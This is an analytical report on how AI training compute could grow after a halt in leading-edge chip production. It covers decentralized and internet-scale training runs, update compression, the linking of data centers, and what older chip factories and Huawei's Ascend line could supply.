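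In April 2026, Google published a version of DiLoCo that would suit a world without new chips, because it lets machines of different ages and speeds work together. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a central program collects one portion of the weights at a time from groups of machines. It waits briefly for slower groups, merges what it has received and sends the result back. If a group breaks down, the others keep working, and it can rejoin later.

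The team tested this with eight groups of chips, four on each of two kinds of TPU. The slowest group ran 18 percent slower than the fastest, even before the team added further delays. Making every group wait for the slowest wasted 16 percent of the computing time. With the short wait, the chips were always busy and the model averaged 55.3 percent on language tests, against 54.4 percent when every group waited for the slowest. Without any wait, the average fell to 51.4 percent, and scores on image tests fell by about a third.

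In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, training split across eight separate groups of chips kept 88 percent of the computing time useful. Ordinary training kept 58 percent useful, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. The real experiments used only thousands of chips and ran on Google's own networks.

### Sending less each time

Groups can also send smaller updates. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 8 or 4 makes an update two to four times smaller, and sending only the largest changes can shrink it much further. Each group adds the changes it did not send to the next round's, so it delays them instead of losing them.

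The team behind the 72-billion-weight model combined these methods. It divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent the 64 largest from each block. Each of those needs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block:

Compression = (4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146 times

The table applies several combinations to a 70-billion-weight model. It gives the time to send one copy of the update over a 1-gigabit line.

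| Method | Data sent per exchange | Time per exchange | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 16 bits | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 500 steps per round, 16 bits | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 2.2 seconds |
| 100 steps per round, 8 bits | 70 GB | 9 minutes | 5.6 seconds |
| 30 steps per round, largest changes only | 1.9 GB | 15 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

Receiving can take longer than sending. If 20 groups each download everyone else's update, each has to receive 19 of them.

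Nous Research, a company that develops open models, has its chips exchange updates at every step but compresses the updates heavily. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* reports that in one test the method cut the data from 74.4 gigabytes to 86.8 megabytes. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the company later shrank the updates to less than a third of their previous size by sending only whether each number was positive or negative.

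### What these methods cost in quality

When groups of chips communicate less while training a model together, the model can be worse for the same amount of computation, and the loss grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI calculates from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that, to make up for this loss, a run split across eight groups needs 1.5 times as much computation as a run with one group. If every eightfold increase in groups multiplied the computation needed by 1.5, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much as one in a single data center. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation.

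Google's newer results are more encouraging. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that training across eight groups matched ordinary training on benchmarks at 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, and that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. But 9 billion weights is small by 2026 standards, and a worldwide network would have far more than eight groups. How much compressing the updates as well would hurt training is less certain, because few researchers have tried all the methods together on large models.

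### The runs so far

The table lists the main runs that trained a model from scratch over the internet, with Meta's Llama 2 for comparison. Computation is counted as six operations per weight per token, as before. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Run | Machines | Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
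| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 servers, each with at least eight B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 48 separate A100s | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | None reported |
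| Llama 2 70B | Meta's own data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with servers from 30 providers on three continents (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). The servers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about eight. Training used 36 to 41 percent of the chips' rated speed, compared with 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3, which Meta trained on tightly linked chips (*Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, 2025). INTELLECT-1 was weak mainly because the run was small. Epoch AI put its general ability close to that of a 1.5-billion-weight Alibaba model trained with a similar amount of computation.

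Consilience, by Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU, though it scored 76 percent on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the training run as a test of whether the network worked. The company then began experiments to improve its mix of training data, which suggests it attributed the poor result more to the training recipe than to the compression.

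The Covenant-72B model is the strongest evidence that training over the internet works. It came from a project first called Templar, which ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in cryptocurrency for contributing computing power. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. Software tested whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions and left out the poor ones. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that about 24 participants were active at a time, the model used updates from about 17, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

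The model slightly beat Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, on MMLU with about half as many training tokens, but did worse on several common-sense tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people would have enjoyed using such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*).

The participants were hardly home users. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100e, and Cruz's *Orion-100B* puts the cost of renting them at about $50 an hour. Their internet links were probably fast as well. Lidin and colleagues assume links of at most 500 megabits a second down and 110 up, and report that each exchange took 70 seconds, against 20 minutes of training. These figures are inconsistent, because a compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits a second would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 megabits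 a second would take ten. The 70 seconds would be about right if the speeds were in megabytes, which would mean links of 4 gigabits a second down and almost 1 up.

In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain services, reported that the same part of Bittensor would next attempt a model with a trillion weights (*Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026)). In August, that part of Bittensor released a model with 8.6 billion weights, which different people had improved in turn. Anyone could download the current best model, improve it however they liked and submit the result, which replaced the old model if it was reliably better at predicting text. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 203 replacements in 70 days and an MMLU score of 75.3 percent, higher than Covenant-72B's.

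Nobody has independently reproduced that score, and the developers have not named their training data or ruled out that it contained test questions. The contest needs little bandwidth, because downloading the 17-gigabyte model takes about two minutes at 1 gigabit a second. But it doesn't pool the participants' computing power, because each replacement builds on one person's work and the effort of everyone who lost that round is wasted.

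### Splitting one model among small machines

In DiLoCo, each group has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per weight, a single RTX 4090 can train a model of at most 1.5 billion weights. Larger models have to be split across machines, with each machine holding a few layers and passing its results to the next. The machines then have to communicate for every batch of text.

Slow connections between machines are less of a problem for very large models than for small ones. According to Epoch AI, as a model gets wider, the data passed between layers grows in proportion to the width, but the arithmetic inside each layer grows with the square of the width. The company Pluralis Research has compressed the data between layers up to 100-fold. It trained an 8-billion-weight model this way, then a 7.5-billion-weight model with volunteers.

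Orion-100B, a much larger attempt by the company Macrocosmos, used 48 A100s rented individually in five American data centers. Each copy of the model took 16 of them to hold, so the network trained three copies. Compression cut the data sent in each handover from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. At the machines' typical upload speed of 856 megabits a second, a handover took about 0.02 seconds. Over a 60-megabit home connection, it would take about 0.3 seconds.

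Cruz reports that training ran at about 65 percent of the speed of the same chips in one place. The run was stopped after two days to save money, having processed only 1.1 billion tokens. At its average speed, including pauses to synchronize, it would have needed almost five years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on. These are the company's own figures, and the run was too short to show whether the finished model would be any good.

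Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, describes a demonstration in which a still larger model, with 176 billion weights, ran on four computers connected over the internet. This also shows only that the connection worked, not that a model was trained.

Macrocosmos also runs Train at Home, a network for home computers. Cruz writes that it works but needs more development before its speed and results are acceptable. No group has yet trained a large, capable model from scratch on gaming cards.

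### Work that needs little communication

Scattered hardware could still matter because reinforcement learning and the generation of training data depend mostly on running a model, which machines can do separately. Some training for scientific AI can also be divided. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes how a University of Wisconsin–Madison team ran small pieces of training jobs in spare GPU time at 13 sites.

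In 2025 Prime Intellect used a network that anyone could join to apply reinforcement learning to QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines generated attempted solutions to problems and sent them to a smaller group of chips, which updated the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on the resulting model, argues that reinforcement learning is well suited to scattered machines because they do not have to stay synchronized.

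Sending the new weights to each machine takes about nine minutes on a 1-gigabit line. The machines can keep writing attempts in the meantime, because this kind of training works with weights that are two to five updates old. Epoch AI reports that the machines writing attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the weights. At that ratio, a cluster of 1,000 H100e doing the updates could use another 4,000 H100e scattered elsewhere, equal on paper to about 12,000 RTX 4090s.

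Generating training data needs even less communication. Each machine downloads a finished model once and sends back only text. In Dean's forecast, a leading company spends about 20 percent of its computing on this work, much of which could move out of the main data center.

The chips that update the weights still need fast links, and reinforcement learning has to start from a capable model. Open models would be available after a halt, but scattered machines could not easily make a much better starting model. Each machine, or small group of machines, also has to hold the whole model, and the largest open models won't fit on a single gaming card. Prime Intellect has split models between machines to generate data, but it trained a larger successor to INTELLECT-2 in one place.

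### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training a leading model over the internet is probably feasible, but that nobody is likely to gather enough chips for it this decade. The largest training runs over the internet had used about one-thousandth as much computation as Grok 4. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years.

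The runs since then have not closed the gap. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished about 15 months earlier. That is about fivefold growth a year, the same as for the largest runs overall. This compares only two runs, but the 20-fold trend seems to result from the first runs being very small.

Epoch AI also found that Templar's network was about 300 times slower than a leading data center, but the gap is probably larger. Epoch AI's figure for the network, 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, is close to the rated 8-bit speed of all the active participants' chips, while its figure for the data center is based on chips reaching 30 percent of their rated speed. If both are counted at their rated speeds, the network is about 1,100 times slower. Colossus 2, the largest site a year later, has more than 3,000 times the rated speed of Templar's network.

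The figures from Covenant-72B allow a rough estimate of what a bigger network would need. Each participant processed 11.8 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes, or 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. About 160 such participants could repeat GPT-4's training run in a year if adding participants did not reduce training quality. With the quality loss that Epoch AI extrapolates, GPT-4's run would take about 540 participants with a combined 10,000 or so H100e, and Grok 4's would take about 29,000 participants with more than 500,000 H100e.

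Epoch AI inferred from two precedents that networks pooling computers over the internet could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. A hundred days at that speed would match GPT-4's training run. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt data center that could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Grok 4's.

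Neither precedent applies well to a production halt. Folding@home gave each volunteer's computer a separate piece of work, so the project shows that people will lend their computers but not that those computers could train a model together. The Bitcoin comparison depends on being able to buy new chips. After a halt, a network would have to attract about a million H100e from people who already owned them and had more reason than before to keep using them.

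A halt would help internet training in one respect, because the leading data centers would stop growing and a network could narrow the gap by recruiting more existing chips. Epoch AI expects leading companies to ignore internet training while they can build better data centers, but it notes that Google and Meta study the same methods partly to reuse older hardware.

### Joining large data centers

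Training across a few large data centers is much easier than training over the public internet, because their owners can connect them with dedicated fiber. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights on about 3,000 GPUs, split between two data centers roughly 1,000 kilometers apart, and reports more than 96 percent of the speed it got from one site. Nvidia was testing its own software, but other projects have also built links fast enough for this.

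Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a 57.6-terabit-per-second link between two data centers 300 kilometers apart. It could carry the 140-gigabyte update from the earlier example in 0.02 seconds. StorageReview's *WhiteFiber's Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* describes a 52-mile commercial link that is almost twice as fast. Sites with links like these can exchange updates at every step, as in ordinary training, without DiLoCo's compromises.

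Distance adds a delay that faster links cannot remove. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber, according to Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training*. Engineers therefore keep most traffic inside each site and send only combined updates between sites.

Microsoft is connecting its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that the company added about 120,000 miles of fiber in the United States in a year. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first. After a halt, companies could not fill bigger sites with new chips, so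 linking existing sites would be the main way left to enlarge a run.

At 40 percent of their rated speed, the five largest sites on Epoch AI's list could together do about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, 60 times the compute used to train Grok 4. They belong to five companies, though, and Amazon's Trainium chips would have to work alongside Nvidia's. Google's tests with two kinds of TPU suggest that mixing chips is possible, but a government would probably have to order the companies to cooperate.

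## What older chip factories could still make

Older factories could keep making AI chips after a halt, but the chips would be weaker and use more electricity, and memory would probably run short before silicon. The chips' performance would depend on which factories survived. Plants at 28 nanometers and older could make chips for running small models, and plants at 12 to 16 nanometers could make chips for training large ones. Plants that make 7-nanometer chips without the newest printing machines could make chips about half as fast as an H100.

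Companies have built AI chips on each of these processes. The table compares some of them with the H100, using figures from Google, Nvidia and Epoch AI. The last two columns show how many of each chip would match 100,000 H100s (roughly OpenAI's whole supply at the end of 2023) and how much power those chips alone would draw.

| Chip | Process | Peak speed, trillion operations a second | Memory | Memory speed, per second | Chips to match 100,000 H100s | Power |
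|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | 28 nm | 92 (8-bit integers) | 8 GB | 0.034 TB | 2.15 million | 160 MW |
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 125 (16-bit) | 16 or 32 GB | 0.9 TB | 800,000 | 240 MW |
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 312 (16-bit) | 80 GB | 2 TB | 320,000 | 130 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7 nm class | About 760 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB | 130,000 | 90 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 7 nm class | 1,000 (8-bit) | 144 GB | 4 TB | 200,000 | Not known |
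| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm class | 989 (16-bit), 1,979 (8-bit) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB | 100,000 | 70 MW |

The V100, A100 and 910C do not support the 8-bit format that developers use for training, so the table compares them with the H100 at 16 bits. Epoch AI does the same for the 910C.

### If only mature factories survived

Google began work on its first TPU after projecting in 2013 that its data centers would have to double if people used voice search for three minutes a day. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months. The chip uses little power for its speed because it multiplies 8-bit integers, which can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers.

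The same choice makes the chip unsuitable for training, which depends on corrections too small for 8-bit integers to record, so Google bought GPUs for that work. Researchers in 2015 often used Nvidia's K80 GPU, another 28-nanometer product. Each of its two processors did 2.8 trillion 32-bit operations a second in Google's servers and was rated at 150 watts. If developers used 16-bit operations on the H100, they would need about 350 K80 processors to match one H100, and those would draw 53 kilowatts, 75 times as much as the H100.

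Engineers could do better today with a new 28-nanometer design. If they replaced the TPU's integer units with 16-bit floating-point units and the chip became only six times slower, it would do about 15 trillion operations a second. Matching an H100 would take 65 of these chips and about seven times the power. This estimate is optimistic, because switching from integer to floating-point arithmetic increases the energy and chip area needed for addition by an even larger factor than for multiplication.

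Slow memory is the TPU's other weakness. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip has to use each byte of weights about 1,350 times before fetching the next. Four of the six programs that made up most of Google's workload used each byte only 64 to 200 times, so the chip spent much of its time waiting for weights. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that giving the TPU the K80's graphics memory would have tripled the speed it achieved in practice.

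The wait would be worse with today's language models. The TPU takes a quarter of a second to read its 8 gigabytes of memory once, so a model that filled it could write only about four tokens a second for each user. The largest model in Google's workload had 100 million weights. Kimi K2.6 has ten thousand times as many, and just storing them at 8 bits each would take about 120 TPUs. Older factories could still make useful chips for speech recognition, image recognition and small language models if those chips had faster memory.

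### If factories of 12 to 16 nanometers survived

Nvidia's V100 was a leading chip for AI research before the A100 replaced it in 2020. It has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chip-to-chip links that carry 300 gigabytes a second, so it can train large models as well as run them. TSMC made the V100, but other companies run manufacturing processes of the same class, including GlobalFoundries in the United States and SMIC in China. The 27,648 V100s in the Summit supercomputer are equivalent to about 3,500 H100s.

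The V100 is probably not the best AI chip that a 12-nanometer factory could make. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) shows that it does nearly six times as many 16-bit operations a second as Nvidia's previous chip, the P100, which TSMC made on a closely related 16-nanometer process. Yet the V100 is only a third larger, according to *Nvidia's Mammoth Volta GPU Aims High for AI, HPC* (AIwire, 2017). Most of the gain came from adding tensor units. Engineers could also use later ideas, such as training in 8-bit numbers, in chips made on the old process, so a calculation based on the V100 probably underestimates what the factory could make.

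Suppose a government wanted 100,000 H100e of new V100s. A factory cuts its chips from silicon discs called wafers. The V100 measures 815 square millimeters, close to the largest chip that a printing machine can make in one piece, and a standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for 63 of them. If half of them worked:

Chips needed = 100,000 × 989 ÷ 125 ≈ 800,000

Wafers needed = 800,000 ÷ (63 × 0.5) ≈ 25,000

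Power needed = 800,000 × 300 watts = 240 megawatts

A large factory might start 50,000 wafers a month, so the order would take up about two weeks of its capacity, though each wafer would spend a few months on the line. The chips would need 240 megawatts, compared with 70 for H100s with the same total computing power. Although 240 megawatts is a lot of electricity, the largest AI data centers already have several times as much.

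Even if only 12 percent of the chips were usable, instead of the assumed half, the order would take about 106,000 wafers, or two months of the factory's capacity. Nvidia could also sell V100s with a few bad computing blocks, because each chip had 84 identical blocks and was sold with only 80 switched on. Chips like Google's first TPU would need no more wafers than V100s. Jouppi and colleagues say only that the TPU is at most half the size of a 662-square-millimeter Intel processor. At half that processor's size, 2.15 million working TPUs would take about 24,000 wafers if half of the chips made failed.

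These chips would still add little to the stock, since 100,000 H100e is about 0.2 percent of all the AI computing power sold by late 2026. If the existing chips wore out at 9 percent a year, replacing the first year's losses would take about 34 million V100s. Two large factories could process enough wafers for that in a year, but other parts would be much harder to find.

### Why wafers may not be the limit

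Replacing 100,000 H100s with 800,000 V100s would take more HBM, 25.6 million gigabytes (32 per chip) instead of 8 million. The V100s would also have about twice the combined memory speed, so they would run trained models better than you would expect from their H100e total.

HBM is hard to make because the stacked chips have to be connected vertically. China has lost access to the three main suppliers, and Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC can supply Huawei with enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 accelerators with 96 gigabytes each. That comes to 23 million gigabytes, slightly less than the V100s made from two weeks of one factory's wafers would need.

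If the three main suppliers survived, however, HBM would be plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers. The V100s would need 25.6 million gigabytes, about 1.5 percent of the memory Nvidia would no longer use if its chip production stopped. In a war that stopped TSMC but spared South Korea, memory might not be a problem.

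Manufacturers would still have to join the memory to the processor. Accelerator makers mount both on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires between them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that one firm does nearly 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need. That firm is TSMC, so the event that closed its processor lines could easily close its packaging lines too. The interposer does not need small transistors, and Chinese companies such as JCET have decades of experience with simpler packaging. But 800,000 V100s would need eight times as many packages as 100,000 H100s.

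Akimitsu also points out that expensive parts are less of a threat to AI than missing ones, because each part is a small share of the final cost. For example, the HBM for the V100s would cost about $260 to $510 million at the $10 to $20 a gigabyte that Epoch AI uses in its estimates. A government that wanted the chips badly could pay several times that, but it could not buy memory that nobody was making.

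Huawei's Ascend 950PR shows one way around the shortage. Epoch AI thinks its memory is closer to the ordinary kind found in phones, which CXMT makes in large amounts. The chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, which runs at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the 910C's. Huawei therefore intends the 950PR for reading users' text, which depends mostly on arithmetic speed, rather than for writing answers.

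New chips also take time to design. Google took 15 months to develop its first TPU, which is close to the fastest a company could expect, and that chip was simple. It came on a plug-in card, ran about a dozen kinds of instruction, and used only 2 percent of its area for control circuits. AIwire reports that Nvidia's V100 took several thousand engineers several years and cost about $3 billion to develop. Nvidia still has the design, but it was made for TSMC's process, and engineers would have to rework much of it before another company's factory could make the chip. A halt of a year or two might end before the first new chips arrived.

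Other buyers would compete for the same factories. Companies that had designed phones, computers, servers and network switches around leading-edge chips would have to use older ones, and carmakers already depend on mature factories. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes this competition at SMIC, which in 2025 gave only a small part of its capacity to Ascend chips because smaller phone processors made more business sense. After a halt, a government could order factories to prioritize AI chips, but AI data centers would also need processors and switches from those factories.

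### If 7-nanometer factories survived

Chipmakers print circuits onto wafers with light. The newest machines, made only by the Dutch firm ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and can print much finer lines than the older deep-ultraviolet machines. But a factory can make 7-nanometer chips with the older machines by printing the finest layers in several passes. TSMC made the A100 this way, and China's SMIC, which cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls, makes Huawei's chips the same way.

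SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC can fit more with extra lithography passes, but each one slows production, raises the cost and adds chances for error. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly the 5- to 7-nanometer class until at least 2030.

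Errors are especially costly for AI chips because the chips are so large. If defects fall at random across a wafer, a chip six times the size has six times as many chances to catch one:

Share of large chips without a defect = (share of small chips without a defect)^(large area ÷ small area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor that measures 137 square millimeters. If 70 percent of those processors had no defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter chips would have none. Designers can save some of the defective chips by switching off the bad blocks, as Nvidia did with the V100.

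Huawei appears to have designed its latest chip, the Ascend 950, around this problem. The chip has two processors of about 400 square millimeters each, while the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, has two of about 665. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, and if no flawed processors could be salvaged, a wafer would yield enough good processors for about 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. Each 950 provides about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.77 for the 910C, but a wafer of 950s would still provide more than twice as much computing power.

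By the same calculation, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 43,000 wafers, less than a month's work for a large factory. This is a rough estimate because the real yields are not public, but it agrees with Epoch's judgment that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is holding Huawei back. Epoch expects that by 2028 Chinese companies will be making more memory, and the low performance of each Huawei chip will become the more important limit.

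#### How much Huawei makes

SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. That would be small compared with the existing stock, but about half the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

These totals overstate what China could make alone. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometer wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024, and stockpiled HBM before American controls took effect. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. Without the chips that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, the total is 750,000 of the 950PR and 240,000 of the 950DT, or about 500,000 H100e. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM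 and no slower memory, the figure would be around 120,000.

Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates low Chinese output. It calculates that 3 million H200s from the United States would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

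Making a million H100e a year would about cover a 2 percent annual loss from a world stock of 45 to 50 million, but not a 9 percent loss. The effect would be larger for China, where accelerators totaled less than 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If a halt stopped TSMC but not SMIC and the Chinese memory makers, the gap between the American and Chinese stocks would therefore narrow a little each year.

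These factories could matter much more in a longer halt. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as it did at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year, about as much as the world had running at the end of 2025. That assumes SMIC can make enough processors and that Chinese factories can keep buying and servicing foreign equipment, which a war over Taiwan might prevent.

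#### The Horinger data center

Horinger, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, is the clearest public example of 7-nanometer chips working in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that since August 2026 the site has had Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers. If they trained in 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of their peak speed, these chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six months.

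In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest site. Epoch AI later raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5 percent. Horinger also gets less computing from each megawatt, about 480 H100e against nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. The site is growing slowly by American standards. Epoch AI projects that it will grow from 104,000 H100e in late December 2026 to 141,000 in early 2028, while the capacity of the largest single site has been doubling every seven months.

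Horinger shows that a company can build a large AI data center from chips of this class. It is weaker evidence of what China could build after a halt, because many of the site's chips probably contain TSMC processors and Korean memory. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, made partly from satellite images.

#### Making weaker chips work together

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips through one fast network, compared with 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack. The company plans to connect up to 8,192 in a system due in late 2026. Data moving between distant chips in that system will have to pass through several shared links, which could become congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the speeds needed to judge how well this works. A cluster of 800,000 V100s would have the same problem on a larger scale, with eight times as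 many chips to connect, power and repair.

Software is another handicap for Chinese chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's earlier *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, but argues that developers could train on them at extra cost when they had no alternative. More recently, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If that is true, the software has improved a good deal, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats it as a claim to be tested.

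Better software could get much more output from the same chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens after engineers changed the program that ran the model. Huawei has published much of its software so that others can improve it, and Chinese developers who could no longer get Nvidia chips would have a strong reason to help.

### Could stacked memory make 14-nanometer chips competitive?

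Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, thinks China can largely do without finer transistors. In a November 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert:domestic 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM processes*, he said that 14-nanometer processors stacked with 18-nanometer memory could perform as well as Nvidia's 4-nanometer chips. He also claimed that a supercomputing center built this way would use 85 percent less energy than a conventional one and cost 57 percent as much. TrendForce (2025) reports that he described the supply chain as entirely Chinese.

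In an ordinary accelerator, data enters and leaves through the edges of the processor. Doubling a processor's width and height gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge, so larger processors are harder to supply with data. Memory bonded directly to the processor's face can send data through the whole surface. Manufacturers attach the memory by hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads on the two chips without solder.

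Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* gives an existing example. AMD stacks extra memory on some of its processors with a connection that carries 2.5 terabytes a second at 0.05 picojoules per bit, or about 1 watt. This memory is very fast, but it is far smaller than the many gigabytes a language model needs. If the method worked with larger memory, it would be particularly useful after a halt, because it would need neither HBM nor TSMC's packaging lines.

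Tom's Hardware found no evidence that the chip Wei described exists or that Chinese companies could build it with the technology they have. Wei gave its speed as 120 trillion operations a second at 60 watts, or 2 trillion per watt, but did not say how many bits each number had. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, reaches 8.33 trillion per watt with 4-bit numbers, the figure Tom's Hardware uses for comparison, but only about 2.1 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Wei's chip would be about as efficient as the B200 if he meant 16-bit numbers, and about a quarter as efficient if he meant 4-bit ones.

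Even if Wei's figure is for 16-bit numbers, it would take 21 of his chips to match one B200. Each would be about as fast as a V100 and use a fifth of the power. Stacking reduces the energy that a chip uses to move data, but it doesn't reduce the energy that 14-nanometer transistors use for each multiplication. Wei would need large savings elsewhere in the design to reach 60 watts, and he has not published any measurements.

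Stacking chips is also hard to do in volume. Both chips have to work, the manufacturer has to align them very precisely, and the memory sits against a hot processor. Epoch AI thinks memory is easier to stack than processors because it runs cooler and tolerates more defects. The Chinese company YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips. Most of the machines for stacking chips come from European firms such as EV Group and Besi. American export controls do not cover most of these machines, but a war could still cut off supplies.

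Huawei is trying the harder task of stacking one processor layer on another. It reports that its first phone chip of this kind, in 2026, fits 54 percent more transistors into the same area and uses 41 percent less power. Phone chips are an easy place to start because they are small and draw perhaps 10 watts. Huawei does not plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030, despite a strong reason to hurry. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could eventually match the transistor density of much finer processes this way, but with worse yields, higher costs and higher power use.
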